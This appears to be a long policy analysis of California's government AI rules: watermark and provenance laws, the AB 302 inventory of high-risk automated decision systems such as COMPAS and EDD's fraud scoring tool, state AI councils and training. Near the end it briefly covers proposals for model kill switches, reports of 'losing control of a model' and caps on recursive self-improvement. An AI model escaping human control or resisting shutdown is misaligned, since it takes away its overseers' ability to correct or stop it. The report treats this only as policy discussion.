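| Companies covered | Makers of public GenAI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users | Makers of any GenAI system open to the public in California |
| Visible mark | The company must offer it as an option | No requirement |
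| Hidden mark | Required | Required, and must indicate whether the system created or altered the content |
| Tool for checking content | Free "AI detection tool" | Free "disclosure verification tool" |

Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), the hidden mark must provide the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with," as far as technically feasible. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day, and only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

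An analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 1000* lists the expansion to all GenAI systems among "various minor adjustments," but Morrison Foerster argues in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that the law significantly reshapes the rules. The law firm is right about small companies, which had no duties as providers until September 30, when they became subject to several.

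The Legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may explain why it dropped the visible option. But a hidden mark helps only people who look for it. Someone who sees a fake wildfire photo on a phone has to suspect it, find a verification tool and upload it. Each company's tool has to recognize only content from that company's own system, so a fake made with Google's model could pass OpenAI's check.

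### Advice for the state's own pictures

The act regulates companies that make GenAI systems, while paragraph 5 is about departments that use them. If the public health department uses a commercial tool to make a picture for a leaflet, the tool's maker must include the hidden mark. The sections the order cites don't require the department to preserve the mark or add a label. Readers of a printed leaflet can't open the file's metadata, so only a visible label is likely to help them.

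The California Department of Technology (CDT) was supposed to advise departments on such choices. The Governor's Office called the planned recommendations the first of their kind in the country. But two days after the deadline, the list of pages on CDT's website included notices about Poppy and the SITeS contracts and nothing on watermarking. The guidance doesn't seem to have been published since. CDT may have sent it directly to departments, since the order requires CDT to "issue" the advice and doesn't mention publication. If CDT finished on time, it wrote the guidance for the original act and now needs to revise it.

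The state manual already bans the use of GenAI for deepfakes and impersonation that would harm people, according to the California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026). The manual's disclaimer rule for GenAI content in government services arguably covers a picture on a benefits page. However, if someone copies the picture, a disclaimer elsewhere on the page doesn't go with it.

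CDT could take much of what it needs from existing sources. *Statement 8*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, advises agencies to choose hidden watermarks according to the use and the risk, include information about origin and authorship, and check that the mark doesn't spoil the image. For visible labels, CDT could use the act's original standard, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act* reproduces. Under that standard, a mark should be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person.

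The order also leaves CDT to decide when an image is "significantly manipulated." CDT could start from SB 1000, which exempts minor changes such as cropping, resizing, sharpening and adjusting the brightness. Under that test, a photo of a flooded road would need no mark if AI only brightened it, but would need one if AI removed a stranded car.

### How long a mark lasts

Pictures rarely stay in their original form. An employee crops one for a newsletter, the website compresses it, and a resident takes a screenshot and posts it elsewhere. The likely effects depend on the kind of mark:

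| Change | Metadata | Hidden watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Survives if the editing software keeps it | Weakens as less of the pattern remains | Disappears if it was in the part removed |
| Compression | May disappear when software saves a new copy | Usually survives mild compression better than heavy | Usually stays readable |
| Screenshot | Disappears | Often survives | Survives if it is in the shot |
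| Re-upload | Depends on the platform | Depends on how much the platform compresses the image | Usually survives |

These effects follow from how the marks work, and survival rates differ between products. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the European Union's new code of practice for AI companies acknowledges that no single method is reliable enough, and in most cases calls for at least two. For images, companies must combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark. The combination makes sense because a screenshot that destroys the metadata may leave the watermark in the pixels intact.

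SB 1000 doesn't specify how much cropping or compression a mark must survive. CDT could test the marks made by the tools departments use. It could make 100 images with each tool, crop them to half their size, compress them heavily, take screenshots, and post and download them again. It could then run every copy through the company's verification tool, which the law requires to be free. Departments would then know when they can rely on a hidden mark and when they need a visible one.

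Even a durable mark needs interpretation. Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026) advises governments to treat a watermark as evidence rather than proof, and notes that some companies already promise to make AI content harder to detect. A disaster aid office might receive a photo of a ruined kitchen with an AI mark because the applicant used a phone app to remove a family member from the picture. Another applicant's photo might have no mark because it came from a tool that doesn't comply with the law. The office would be wrong to reject the first claim or accept the second based only on whether the photo has a mark.

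### The ban on removing marks

Newsom signed AB 2713 the same day as SB 1000. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a law "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark," which seems to be AB 2713. The description is much broader than the law.

CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026) shows that the ban applies only to large online platforms, such as social networks, file-sharing services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. The law doesn't stop an individual from deleting a mark. From January 1, 2027, these platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures, as far as compliance is technically feasible. They must also detect any of this data that follows widely adopted standards and show users whether it identifies content as AI-made.

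Most of this ban was already law. The California State Assembly's *AB 2713* shows that existing law prohibited stripping data from content that people upload to a platform or that the platform distributes. AB 2713 adds content that people download, so a picture saved from a social network should keep the data about its history.

Before the September changes, ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe’s Article 50* pointed out that the act didn't prohibit distributing tools designed to remove provenance data. Neither SB 1000 nor AB 2713 adds such a ban, so the new rule should reduce accidental loss of this data on big platforms far more than deliberate removal.

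It also probably doesn't cover the state's own websites, which aren't social networks or search engines. If a department's web software removes metadata when it resizes an image, the mark could be lost before any platform has a duty to preserve it. CDT could prevent this by telling web staff to check the published copy of each image as well as the original.

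## The state's inventory of high-risk automated systems

California's prisons, public universities and unemployment office use software that scores people. A 2023 law, AB 302, requires the California Department of Technology (CDT) to ask state agencies every year which such systems they use for important decisions, and to report the answers to the Legislature. CDT reported no systems in use in January 2025 and six in June 2026, including one that the state's prisons had used for at least a decade.

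### What AB 302 requires

Newsom signed AB 302 on October 13, 2023, five weeks after his first GenAI order. The Greenlining Institute, a racial and economic justice group, sponsored the bill, and nine other groups supported it, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) lists no opponents. Greenlining accepted that the state would automate more of its work, but wanted the public to know where. The committee's example of what could go wrong was a Michigan system that wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

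Under the law, an automated decision system uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a "simplified output," such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. The system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The law names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. A system can be high-risk even if it contains no modern AI and a person makes the final decision.

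Agencies must report systems they have proposed, are developing or already use. For each one, CDT must describe the decision, the benefits and alternatives, any research on how well the system works, the personal data it uses, and any measures to prevent errors and bias or let people contest a result. AB 302 doesn't require an agency to fix or stop using a system, and the reporting duty ends on January 1, 2029.

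The California Department of Technology (CDT) collects the information through an online survey of agencies' chief information officers. Agencies must respond even if they have nothing to report. CDT's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three examples of high-risk systems: AI that recommends approving or denying benefits, GenAI that ranks job applications, and a statistical model that identifies crime suspects. CDT tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

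### The first inventory

The California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies for the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Of the 198 that responded, none reported a high-risk system.

Lawmakers had good reason to expect agencies to report some high-risk systems. In 2023 the bill's author, Assemblymember Chris Ward, had said that agencies were already using automated systems to detect fraud in unemployment claims and tax filings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had listed software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime as a likely high-risk system. The state's corrections department and its Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, both used such tools but reported no high-risk systems.

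Jonathan Porat, CDT's chief technology officer, told CalMatters (2025) that it was up to agencies to interpret the law. He said CDT might know that an agency had a contract for a system, but not whether or how the agency used it. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, write in a CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), that they requested CDT's data and received one spreadsheet with "no" entered for every agency.

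The California Employment Development Department (EDD) refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud detection algorithm, because the information might help criminals. But EDD had already told the Legislature, in its *Fraud Tools Assessment* signed in February 2025, that the tool screened new claims and prevented 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims in the first nine months of 2024. EDD therefore used the tool in 2024, the same year it reported no high-risk systems to CDT.

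Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms under another bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems that did not meet the survey's definition. That explanation is weak, because AB 302 covers proposed systems too.

### The second inventory

The second report was due by January 1, 2026, and the California Department of Technology released it on June 12. The report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, lists eight systems at four agencies: the corrections department, the California State University (CSU), the Employment Development Department and the Department of Cannabis Control. Six are in use, one is in development, and one was a trial that CSU ended in October 2025.

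| System | Purpose | Decision it affects | Main safeguards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (corrections) | Scores prisoners' needs, such as drug treatment | Rehabilitation plan | Staff can override the score; interviewer training; periodic outside studies |
| California Static Risk Assessment (corrections) | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release | Priority for education; access to reentry programs; level of parole supervision | University researchers recheck the scoring; appeals of automated scores go to counties |
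| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System (corrections) | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | Sanctions and discharge from parole | Agents can override with reasons; a report tracks overrides of sanctions |
| Proctorio (CSU) | Flags possible cheating in online exams | Whether a student cheated | Appeals; instructor training; limited access to reports |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector (CSU) | Estimates whether AI wrote an assignment | Whether a student broke academic rules | Human review before discipline; appeals; faculty training |
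| Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect (EDD) | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk | Whether to ask for more information before deciding eligibility | Human review; internal bias reviews; appeal to an administrative law judge |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer (in development) | Checks pictures of packaging | Whether a package illegally appeals to children | Tests against inspectors' results; planned quarterly reviews; staff review on request |
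| Customized GPT (CSU, discontinued) | Checked job applications for minimum qualifications | Which applicants advanced | Human review |

Most of the safeguards rely on a person checking or overriding the result, but the inventory includes no figures on how often that happens. If parole agents change one recommendation in 200 rather than one in four, the software has much more influence and in practice makes most of the decisions. The corrections department already tracks overrides of recommended sanctions, so it could publish the rate.

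The static risk assessment has an especially weak appeal process. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. A score of 5, the highest, excludes the prisoner from community reentry programs. The parole system also uses the score to recommend sanctions and discharge, so an error in an old arrest record could affect someone from prison through the end of parole.

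CSU is unusually frank in its entry on Turnitin, citing studies in which detectors wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated, especially writing by people whose first language isn't English. But it lists no accuracy or bias tests of its own for Turnitin or Proctorio. Human review helps less with a Turnitin flag than with a criminal record, because an instructor usually can't prove who wrote an essay.

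### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Staff ask the prisoner 74 questions in an interview, and the software scores the prisoner's needs in six areas, including substance abuse, antisocial thinking, and likely problems with work and housing after release. A high score for substance abuse, for example, triggers a referral to treatment. A counselor can override the result.

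The dispute over COMPAS began in 2016 with an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the investigation when it considered AB 302. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. After accounting for criminal history, age and gender, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to be rated at higher risk of committing another crime. For violent crime, the difference was 77 percent.

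Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of another arrest for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true, as a simplified example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high-risk but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |

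In both groups, 60 percent of the people rated high-risk are arrested again, so the tool meets Northpointe's standard. But among people who are not arrested again, the tool rates 40 percent of Group A (20 of 50) and 10 percent of Group B (8 of 80) as high-risk, the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. Researchers later proved that when groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect tool can make a high rating equally reliable for both groups and also give them equal rates of both kinds of error. A government that uses such a tool has to decide which inequality matters more.

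Rearrest is also a flawed measure of crime. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same behavior, so a tool can look accurate by predicting where police patrol.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time on the Florida data. Untrained people recruited online did about as well after reading a short description of each defendant.

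The Florida results don't transfer directly to California's prisons. The corrections department says it uses COMPAS mainly to identify needs and uses the static risk assessment to predict arrests. When a score leads to drug treatment, an inflated score may help a prisoner get a place in treatment. But the department also says COMPAS can identify "High Risk" people for closer parole supervision, and for them an inflated score means more monitoring.

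Results from California would be more informative than the Florida ones. The California Department of Technology reports that the corrections department periodically commissions independent studies of COMPAS, but the entry gives no accuracy rate and no comparison by race. It cites only a RAND report on risk assessment tools in general. The department also presents the static risk assessment as a "second opinion" on COMPAS. This is a limited check because COMPAS mostly measures needs and the static assessment predicts arrests, so the two can disagree even when both are right.

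### The unemployment fraud tool

EDD hired Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to check its claims for signs of fraud, according to the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*. At the time, criminals were using stolen identities to collect pandemic benefits on a large scale, mostly from a temporary federal program with few safeguards.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that the consultant, which it does not name, reviewed nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent. EDD stopped payments on all of them without warning the workers, who had to verify their identity to reopen their accounts. About 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without payments. Someone receiving the state's average benefit of about $330 a week would have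 missed nearly $1,000 in three weeks.

Johnson writes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, a 2026 CalMatters article, that 600,000 people had their benefits paused. That is the number of legitimate claims among the 1.1 million that EDD stopped.

At least 55 percent of the flags were therefore wrong, and the true share was probably higher, because many people who never verified their identity may have been eligible. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that by February 2021, EDD had counted about 409,000 people who had verified their identity and 454,000 who had never opened the email asking them to. EDD classified only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. Some of the people who never opened the email were surely criminals, but others may have gone back to work or run out of benefits.

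Much of the harm came from how EDD handled flagged claims. A tool that wrongly flags 6 percent of 10 million claims will affect 600,000 people, but a flag doesn't have to stop payments. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that EDD could have given workers 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them. This would have let some criminals collect for another month but spared most legitimate claimants the interruption.

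The California Employment Development Department (EDD) now uses the scores to decide when to ask a claimant for more information, and says that a person reviews every result. Its *Fraud Tools Assessment* for 2020 to 2022 describes a change in January 2022 meant to reduce the number of legitimate claimants affected. It also credits the tool with preventing about 703,000 fraudulent claims in 2020 and 51,000 in 2022. These figures don't measure the tool's harm to honest workers. EDD tracks false positives, according to the 2026 inventory, but the inventory doesn't give the rate.

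EPIC, which asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters, says the company usually keeps control of the system's source code and data, so agencies and claimants often can't tell why the system flagged a claim. EDD acknowledged in its earlier assessment that some of the vendor's information was proprietary and said it would ask for full access. The inventory lists criminal records and the location of mobile devices among the data the tool uses.

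### What changed between the two surveys

For the first inventory, CDT surveyed agencies, reminded them to respond and accepted their answers. For the second, it also asked agencies that reported a high-risk system whether they had switched on the system's automated features, whom it affected and how staff used the output. Agencies could also add a system after the deadline.

The second survey went to 182 agencies. The number fell mostly because CDT had counted CSU's campuses separately the first time. Of the 175 that responded, ten reported at least one system, and six of these withdrew their entries after reconsidering:

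- Caltrans withdrew its congestion and road safety tools.
- The Department of Finance withdrew its tool for analyzing bills.
- The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a data analysis system.
- The state's health care data agency withdrew a funding portal.
- The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine withdrew cybersecurity software.
- The California Science Center withdrew a system whose automated features it had turned off.

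CDT agreed with all six. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, because software that blocks hackers or summarizes a bill doesn't make decisions about particular people. Caltrans is right that its tools study roads rather than individuals. But it also said its road safety tool doesn't assist human decisions, even though its engineers use it to draft suggested improvements for dangerous locations.

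CDT told lawmakers that it had validated the responses, and Johnson reports that CDT attributed the longer list to its more thorough review. CDT interviewed only agencies that had already reported something, so the interviews can explain why seven systems came off the list but can't fully explain why the total rose from zero. The corrections department and EDD must have changed their answers first, and CDT doesn't seem to have explained why they did. Press coverage of the first inventory may have made it harder for them to report "none" again.

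### What self-reporting still misses

About 165 agencies reported no high-risk systems in the second survey and, as far as the inventory shows, were not interviewed. Nobody checks their answers, just as nobody checks a vendor's attestation about its safeguards. In CalMatters, Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that they think belong on the list. One assesses disabled people for home care and has led to cuts in their services. The other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. Because AB 302 covers systems that assist decisions about access to health care, the second may belong on the list even if it only helps direct care to patients, as an agency might argue.

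CDT also didn't make clear whether agencies can leave out "tax-related" systems, which it notes are not among the six areas named in the law. The law introduces those areas with the word "including," so a tax system with a significant legal effect should qualify. CDT accepted two systems outside the six areas, one for unemployment benefits and one for cannabis packaging.

The law also leaves gaps in the inventory by exempting the University of California, the Legislature and the courts. It doesn't cover cities, counties or school districts either, so the inventory wouldn't include a city police department's face recognition software.

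CDT tells its critics that California has a "federated governance model," in which each agency decides what to report. This makes some sense, since EDD understands its fraud tool better than CDT does. But an agency also has a reason to answer "no" when asked whether it uses high-risk systems, because it then doesn't have to describe its safeguards and avoids press attention.

Without a new law, CDT could check some of these answers against state contracts, agencies' reports to the Legislature and published regulations. Checking the regulations would have shown that the corrections department's first answer was wrong, because they require the department to use its scoring tools. CDT could also interview a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing. If one in ten of those agencies had left out a system, a sample of 20 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one that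 had.

Copeland and Glaberson think better reporting would still fail. They argue that transparency laws accept automated decisions and then build a bureaucracy around them. They are right that AB 302 gives residents no protection from a bad system. But the inventory has already produced useful information, such as the fact that the corrections department cannot correct an automated score, and lawmakers who want to restrict these systems need to know where they are. In May 2026 the Legislature dropped SB 1248, which would have barred state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision. The bill might have changed little for the listed systems, since agencies say people make or review the decisions.

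### Which rules cover generative AI

Only two of the eight listed systems are clearly generative: the cannabis packaging tool, which uses an OpenAI model, and CSU's discontinued GPT. Newsom's order promotes GenAI, and none of its tasks concerns the AB 302 inventory. The state's separate GenAI risk assessment doesn't apply to older scoring systems such as COMPAS, no matter how much they affect people's lives.

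| Tool | Generative? | In the 2026 inventory? | GenAI risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | No | Yes | No |
| Cannabis packaging tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caltrans' road tools | Yes | Withdrawn | Yes |
| Poppy | Yes | No | Not required of departments that subscribe |

"High-risk" has different meanings in the two sets of rules. A GenAI tool can be high-risk on the state's form because it processes confidential data, even if it makes no decision about anyone. Under AB 302, a system is high-risk because of its effect on people. Johnson notes that the inventory leaves out Poppy and the governor's GenAI pilots. Those omissions are probably correct as long as employees use the tools to draft and research. If a caseworker began asking Poppy which applicants to reject, the department would have to report that use.

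The state discloses less about its high-risk GenAI than about its older systems. Newsom's 2023 order also called for an inventory of high-risk GenAI uses. CDT declined to give CalMatters a copy, and Vitaliy Panych, then the CISO, called releasing it an unnecessary security risk. CDT could probably publish at least each tool's purpose and safeguards, since its AB 302 inventory includes both even for EDD's fraud detection.

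SB 896 leaves a gap in residents' protection when a system isn't generative. It requires a disclaimer when GenAI communicates with someone about benefits, but it doesn't require EDD to tell a worker that a fraud score delayed a claim.

The next inventory is due by January 1, 2027. CalHR will have to decide whether to report its new resume-matching tool, which recommends state jobs but leaves the choice to the job seeker.

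## Councils, strategy, training and public consultation

California lets each department judge whether its own systems are high-risk, so those judgments depend heavily on how well its managers understand AI. To improve that understanding, paragraph 4 of the order gave GovOps and its departments until July 28, 2026, to share good practice through two groups, update the State Digital Strategy and expand training. Both groups and more than 20 AI courses existed before Newsom signed the order. The updated strategy does not seem to be public.

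### The State Technology Council

The State Technology Council brings together officials who run technology across state government. The California Department of Technology's *California State Government Annual Technology Strategy Sponsors* lists the 16 members who helped write Envision 2026, the state's technology plan for 2024 through 2026. The state chief information officer, who also heads the department, chaired the council. Ten members were information officers for agencies such as transportation and corrections. The others included technology chiefs from the state tax board, the lottery and the Department of Justice.

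Paragraph 4(b) calls for good practice on buying AI and on protecting privacy and civil liberties. A council of technology chiefs is an odd choice for some of this work. Neither DGS, which runs state purchasing, nor the state's Civil Rights Department had its own member on the list.

The council approves the priorities in each year's technology roadmap and endorses common methods, such as a way to choose which services to digitize. But state law makes the CIO responsible for setting and enforcing technology policy, according to the 2026 roadmap, *Envision 2026*, from the California Department of Technology (CDT). The CIO also maintains the technology chapters of the state manual, according to Justia's *2024 California Code*, and those chapters include the GenAI rules. A practice that the council recommends therefore binds departments only if CDT turns it into a rule. The statewide plan also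 leaves departments some discretion, since they are supposed to align their own plans with it "where appropriate," according to CDT's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

CDT does not seem to have published the council's charter or founding date. It publishes the plan, the yearly roadmaps and an annual report. The roadmap describes the annual report as "celebrating the value realized" from the state's projects, so the report is a poor source of information about failures. One of the roadmap's targets is for departments to submit 95 percent of their quarterly updates, which measures whether they report on time but not whether their projects work.

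The council also lost its chair a week after Newsom signed the order, when CIO Liana Bailey-Crimmins retired on April 6. Her job stayed open for more than three weeks, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Appoints GovOps Insider to Fill CDT Director Spot*. Her successor, Chris Given, came from GovOps. Jonathan Porat, the chief technology officer, announced his resignation, also in April. On August 20, three weeks after the order's deadline, Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *California names former 18F official as chief technology officer* that the state had chosen Ayushi Roy to succeed him.

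### The AI Community

The order's "AI Community of Practice," which CDT usually calls the AI Community, is open to any interested state employee. It mostly holds online talks and has no power to set rules.

The group was meeting by October 2020, according to the California Department of Technology's *AI Community Meetings*, although the State Digital Strategy dates it to early 2024. The strategy's date may refer to a relaunch, since the list of meetings has a gap of almost a year before November 2023, when officials used a session to explain Newsom's first GenAI order.

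One session in June 2025 drew more than 200 employees from 67 departments and agencies, according to the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Shaping AI in State Government* (2025). That averages only about three people from each, so the group's influence depends on whether attendees pass on what they hear. CDT describes the meetings as monthly but lists only six for 2025.

CDT scheduled two sessions during the order's 120 days, one on cybersecurity on May 15 and one on early uses of AI in California on July 22, six days before the deadline. The second had strong speakers, including Daniel Ho, whose Stanford lab is helping to evaluate AskCA. Neither title mentions purchasing or civil liberties, although the speakers may have covered both. Two sessions were probably enough to comply with the order because its wording is loose.

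### A strategy due by September

CDT had already planned much of the work in these three tasks. Its roadmap for 2026, written before the order, contains a similar project for each:

| Task in the order, due July 28 | CDT's earlier plan for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share good practice on AI | Write best practices with departments by the end of September |
| Update the State Digital Strategy | Publish the update by the end of September |
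| Expand training | Add three courses by the end of June and hold the first GenAI boot camp for technologists by the end of December |

For the strategy, the order mainly moved the deadline forward by about two months and specified what the update should say about GenAI.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) worked with GovOps and ODI on the first State Digital Strategy and released it on July 12, 2023 (Porat, 2023, *Unveiling the Future with California's New Digital Strategy*). It covers designing services around their users, building them in small steps, setting common standards, and training staff. The chapters on these topics do not mention AI. CDT's *California State Digital Strategy* now includes progress notes from 2025 that refer to GenAI test environments and guidance. These notes do not meet the requirement because they describe finished work, while Newsom wanted the update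 to identify ways GenAI could make government more transparent, accountable and accessible.

The notes also use a loose standard to mark nine of eleven objectives as completed. The first objective was to reduce the number of places residents must go for state information and services, but the notes don't include that number from before or after. CDT counted another objective, creating a Technology Innovation Advisory Committee, as completed after merging the committee into another one.

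Two related strategies came out in 2026, but neither replaces the Digital Strategy. ODI wrote a new data strategy, and on July 31 the Governor of California (2026) announced Cal-Secure 2.0, an updated cybersecurity strategy that CDT had planned to publish by the end of June. If CDT has finished the Digital Strategy update but is holding it back, departments can't use it to plan their budgets. If it hasn't finished, it has missed both Newsom's deadline and its own.

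### Courses for state employees

By December 2025 the state had developed more than 20 AI courses for its employees, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts*. CalHR and ODI created a five-course certificate on the foundations of GenAI. CDT offers technical training in security, data analytics, engineering and project management. Managers can take a free course on using AI across an organization with their supervisors' approval. UC Davis, Sacramento State and the technology company Cisco help with training on adoption, ethics and governance.

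The order called for more training with industry and nonprofit partners. The clearest addition since then is the free training that Anthropic promised in June as part of its agreement on Claude. This meets the order's wording, but a company that trains its own customers has little reason to teach them when to use a rival's product or none at all. CalHR and ODI are better placed to teach that in their courses.

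The governor's announcement gives the number of courses but not the number of employees trained. It also lists AI "boot camps" among the courses already developed, but CDT's roadmap schedules the first GenAI boot camp for technologists for late 2026. The announcement may refer to other boot camps, or to one that CDT had designed but not yet held.

Even high attendance would be weak evidence of what employees learned. CalHR could show employees ten sample documents before and after a course and ask which ones they may enter into Poppy. If they still got a personnel memo wrong afterward, the course would have failed at one of its most important tasks.

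### The outside advisers

Newsom introduced the California Innovation Council and the Emerging Technology Accelerator on December 16, 2025, more than three months before the order, which mentions neither. The council has 33 listed members, mostly from universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups, in four working groups on children's online safety, technology fraud, government services, and the economy and workforce. The members include former U.S. Senator Laphonza Butler and an official of the California Chamber of Commerce.

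The Accelerator is a set of partnerships with six organizations: Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, UC Berkeley, the Mozilla Foundation, the Tech Talent Project, U.S. Digital Response and Nava Labs. They help the state design, build and evaluate digital services, and have worked on projects including AskCA.

The names are confusing. Newsom's announcement uses three for the council, including "Technology Innovation Council." CDT's roadmap has an internal Technology Innovation Advisory Council, made responsible for AI readiness under the State Technology Council, even though the Digital Strategy says CDT had merged a committee of almost the same name into another one in 2025. Their powers are easier to tell apart:

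| Body | Who belongs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| State CIO | The head of CDT | Set and enforce technology policy under state law |
| GovOps | A cabinet-level agency | Oversee its departments; designate AI verifiers and register auditors under the 2026 laws |
| State Technology Council | Senior state technology officials | Approve yearly priorities and endorse common methods |
| AI Community | Interested state employees | Share experience |
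| Innovation Council | Mostly outside experts | Advise |
| Emerging Technology Accelerator | Six outside organizations, with GovOps, CDT and ODI | Help build and evaluate services |

Six of the seven people in the Innovation Council's working group on government services come from organizations or universities in the Accelerator, so the same small group of outsiders advises the state on what to build, helps build it and helps judge the result. They are capable, and a state with a limited budget benefits from their help, but the overlap adds to the doubt about how independent AskCA's evaluators are. The state should therefore publish the evaluations in full, including the test questions and the errors.

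### Engaged California

Engaged California is the state's online forum for public deliberation. ODI and GovOps run it with Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The state modeled it on work in Taiwan. Participants discuss a problem and look for proposals they can agree on, which they couldn't do in a poll.

Newsom announced the first pilot in February 2025, after the Los Angeles fires. Thousands of local people contributed, and fire survivors helped rank recovery priorities. The pilot produced 19 recommendations for government action. In the second pilot, announced in July 2025, more than 1,450 state employees offered more than 2,500 ideas for making government work better.

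The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, presents the ratio of ideas to participants as evidence that people "invest in the process" when they feel heard. The employees submitted about 1.7 ideas each, but that doesn't show whether they felt heard, since people with an idea to offer were the most likely to sign up. The announcement doesn't report how many of the 19 recommendations and 2,500 ideas the state carried out, which would be more convincing evidence.

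The first statewide round opened on May 7, 2026, and was about AI. In its first phase, any resident could create a profile, describe how AI affected their work and suggest what the government should do. The second phase was planned for later that summer. The state would choose a smaller group that reflected California's workforce to discuss the suggestions in live forums. A final report would follow, but Newsom gave no date for it.

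The second phase should produce better evidence of public opinion than the first. People who volunteer to write about AI and jobs probably have strong views, and a selected group can correct for that. But a group that reflects the workforce could leave out retirees and people who have given up looking for work, including some who lost their jobs to AI.

The round was also a limited way to hear what residents think of the state's own AI. Fox-Sowell's *California invites residents to help shape statewide AI policy* lists the responsible use of GenAI in government among the round's subjects, while Newsom's announcement concentrates on work and the economy. N-5-26 doesn't require the state to consult the public about AskCA, vendor certifications or anything else in the order. ODI could use the forum to ask whether residents would accept AskCA's rule on sharing data with law enforcement, since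 AskCA's volunteer testers can't answer for everyone else.

### GovOps and the AI developers

Under N-5-26, GovOps helps the state buy and use AI. Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on September 18, 2026, gave it a different job. GovOps must set its criteria for AI verifiers under SB 813 by May 1, 2027, and open the auditor registry under AB 1405 by December 1.

Newsom also gave GovOps 59 days to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. GovOps had to consider at least four changes: placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs, having verifiers check the developers' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and making companies report more incidents of losing control of a model. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the order revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

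GovOps's report became public on November 18, two days after it was due. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation. GovOps recommended state standards, independent testing, verified plans for companies to shut down their models, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It also went beyond Newsom's four questions by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

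All of this would need legislation. The state would also need a way to make a shutdown order work. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

GovOps's speed on the November report makes its silence on N-5-26 harder to excuse. It published 85 pages on a highly technical subject in two months, but its recommendations on contractor responsibility still do not appear to be public more than four months after the July deadline.

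### Staff and money

Neither executive order came with money or new positions. A governor can reassign employees, but the Legislature has to approve new spending.

The timing makes it hard to fund the work on verifiers and auditors. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, after lawmakers had passed the 2026 budget. The next regular budget starts on July 1, 2027, two months after GovOps must post its criteria for verifiers. Unless the Legislature adds money before then, GovOps will have to rely mostly on existing staff and funds. It can't collect fees from auditors until it has built the registry.

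StateScoop reports that CDT's 2026 budget included $1 million, then $550,000 a year, to modernize its internal operations, including a 20-year-old billing system. That money isn't for its new AI duties. The new CIO, Given, citing budget limits, favors small improvements with measurable returns over multiyear projects, according to SC Media's *California’s new CIO focuses on modernizing legacy systems and AI*.

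This approach is sensible for a tool like Poppy, which CDT can expand one department at a time, but it works less well for oversight. Someone has to read the risk assessments, check departments' answers to the high-risk survey and investigate complaints about auditors, and few of those jobs produce savings that would justify them in a budget request.

### What happens to an order when the governor leaves

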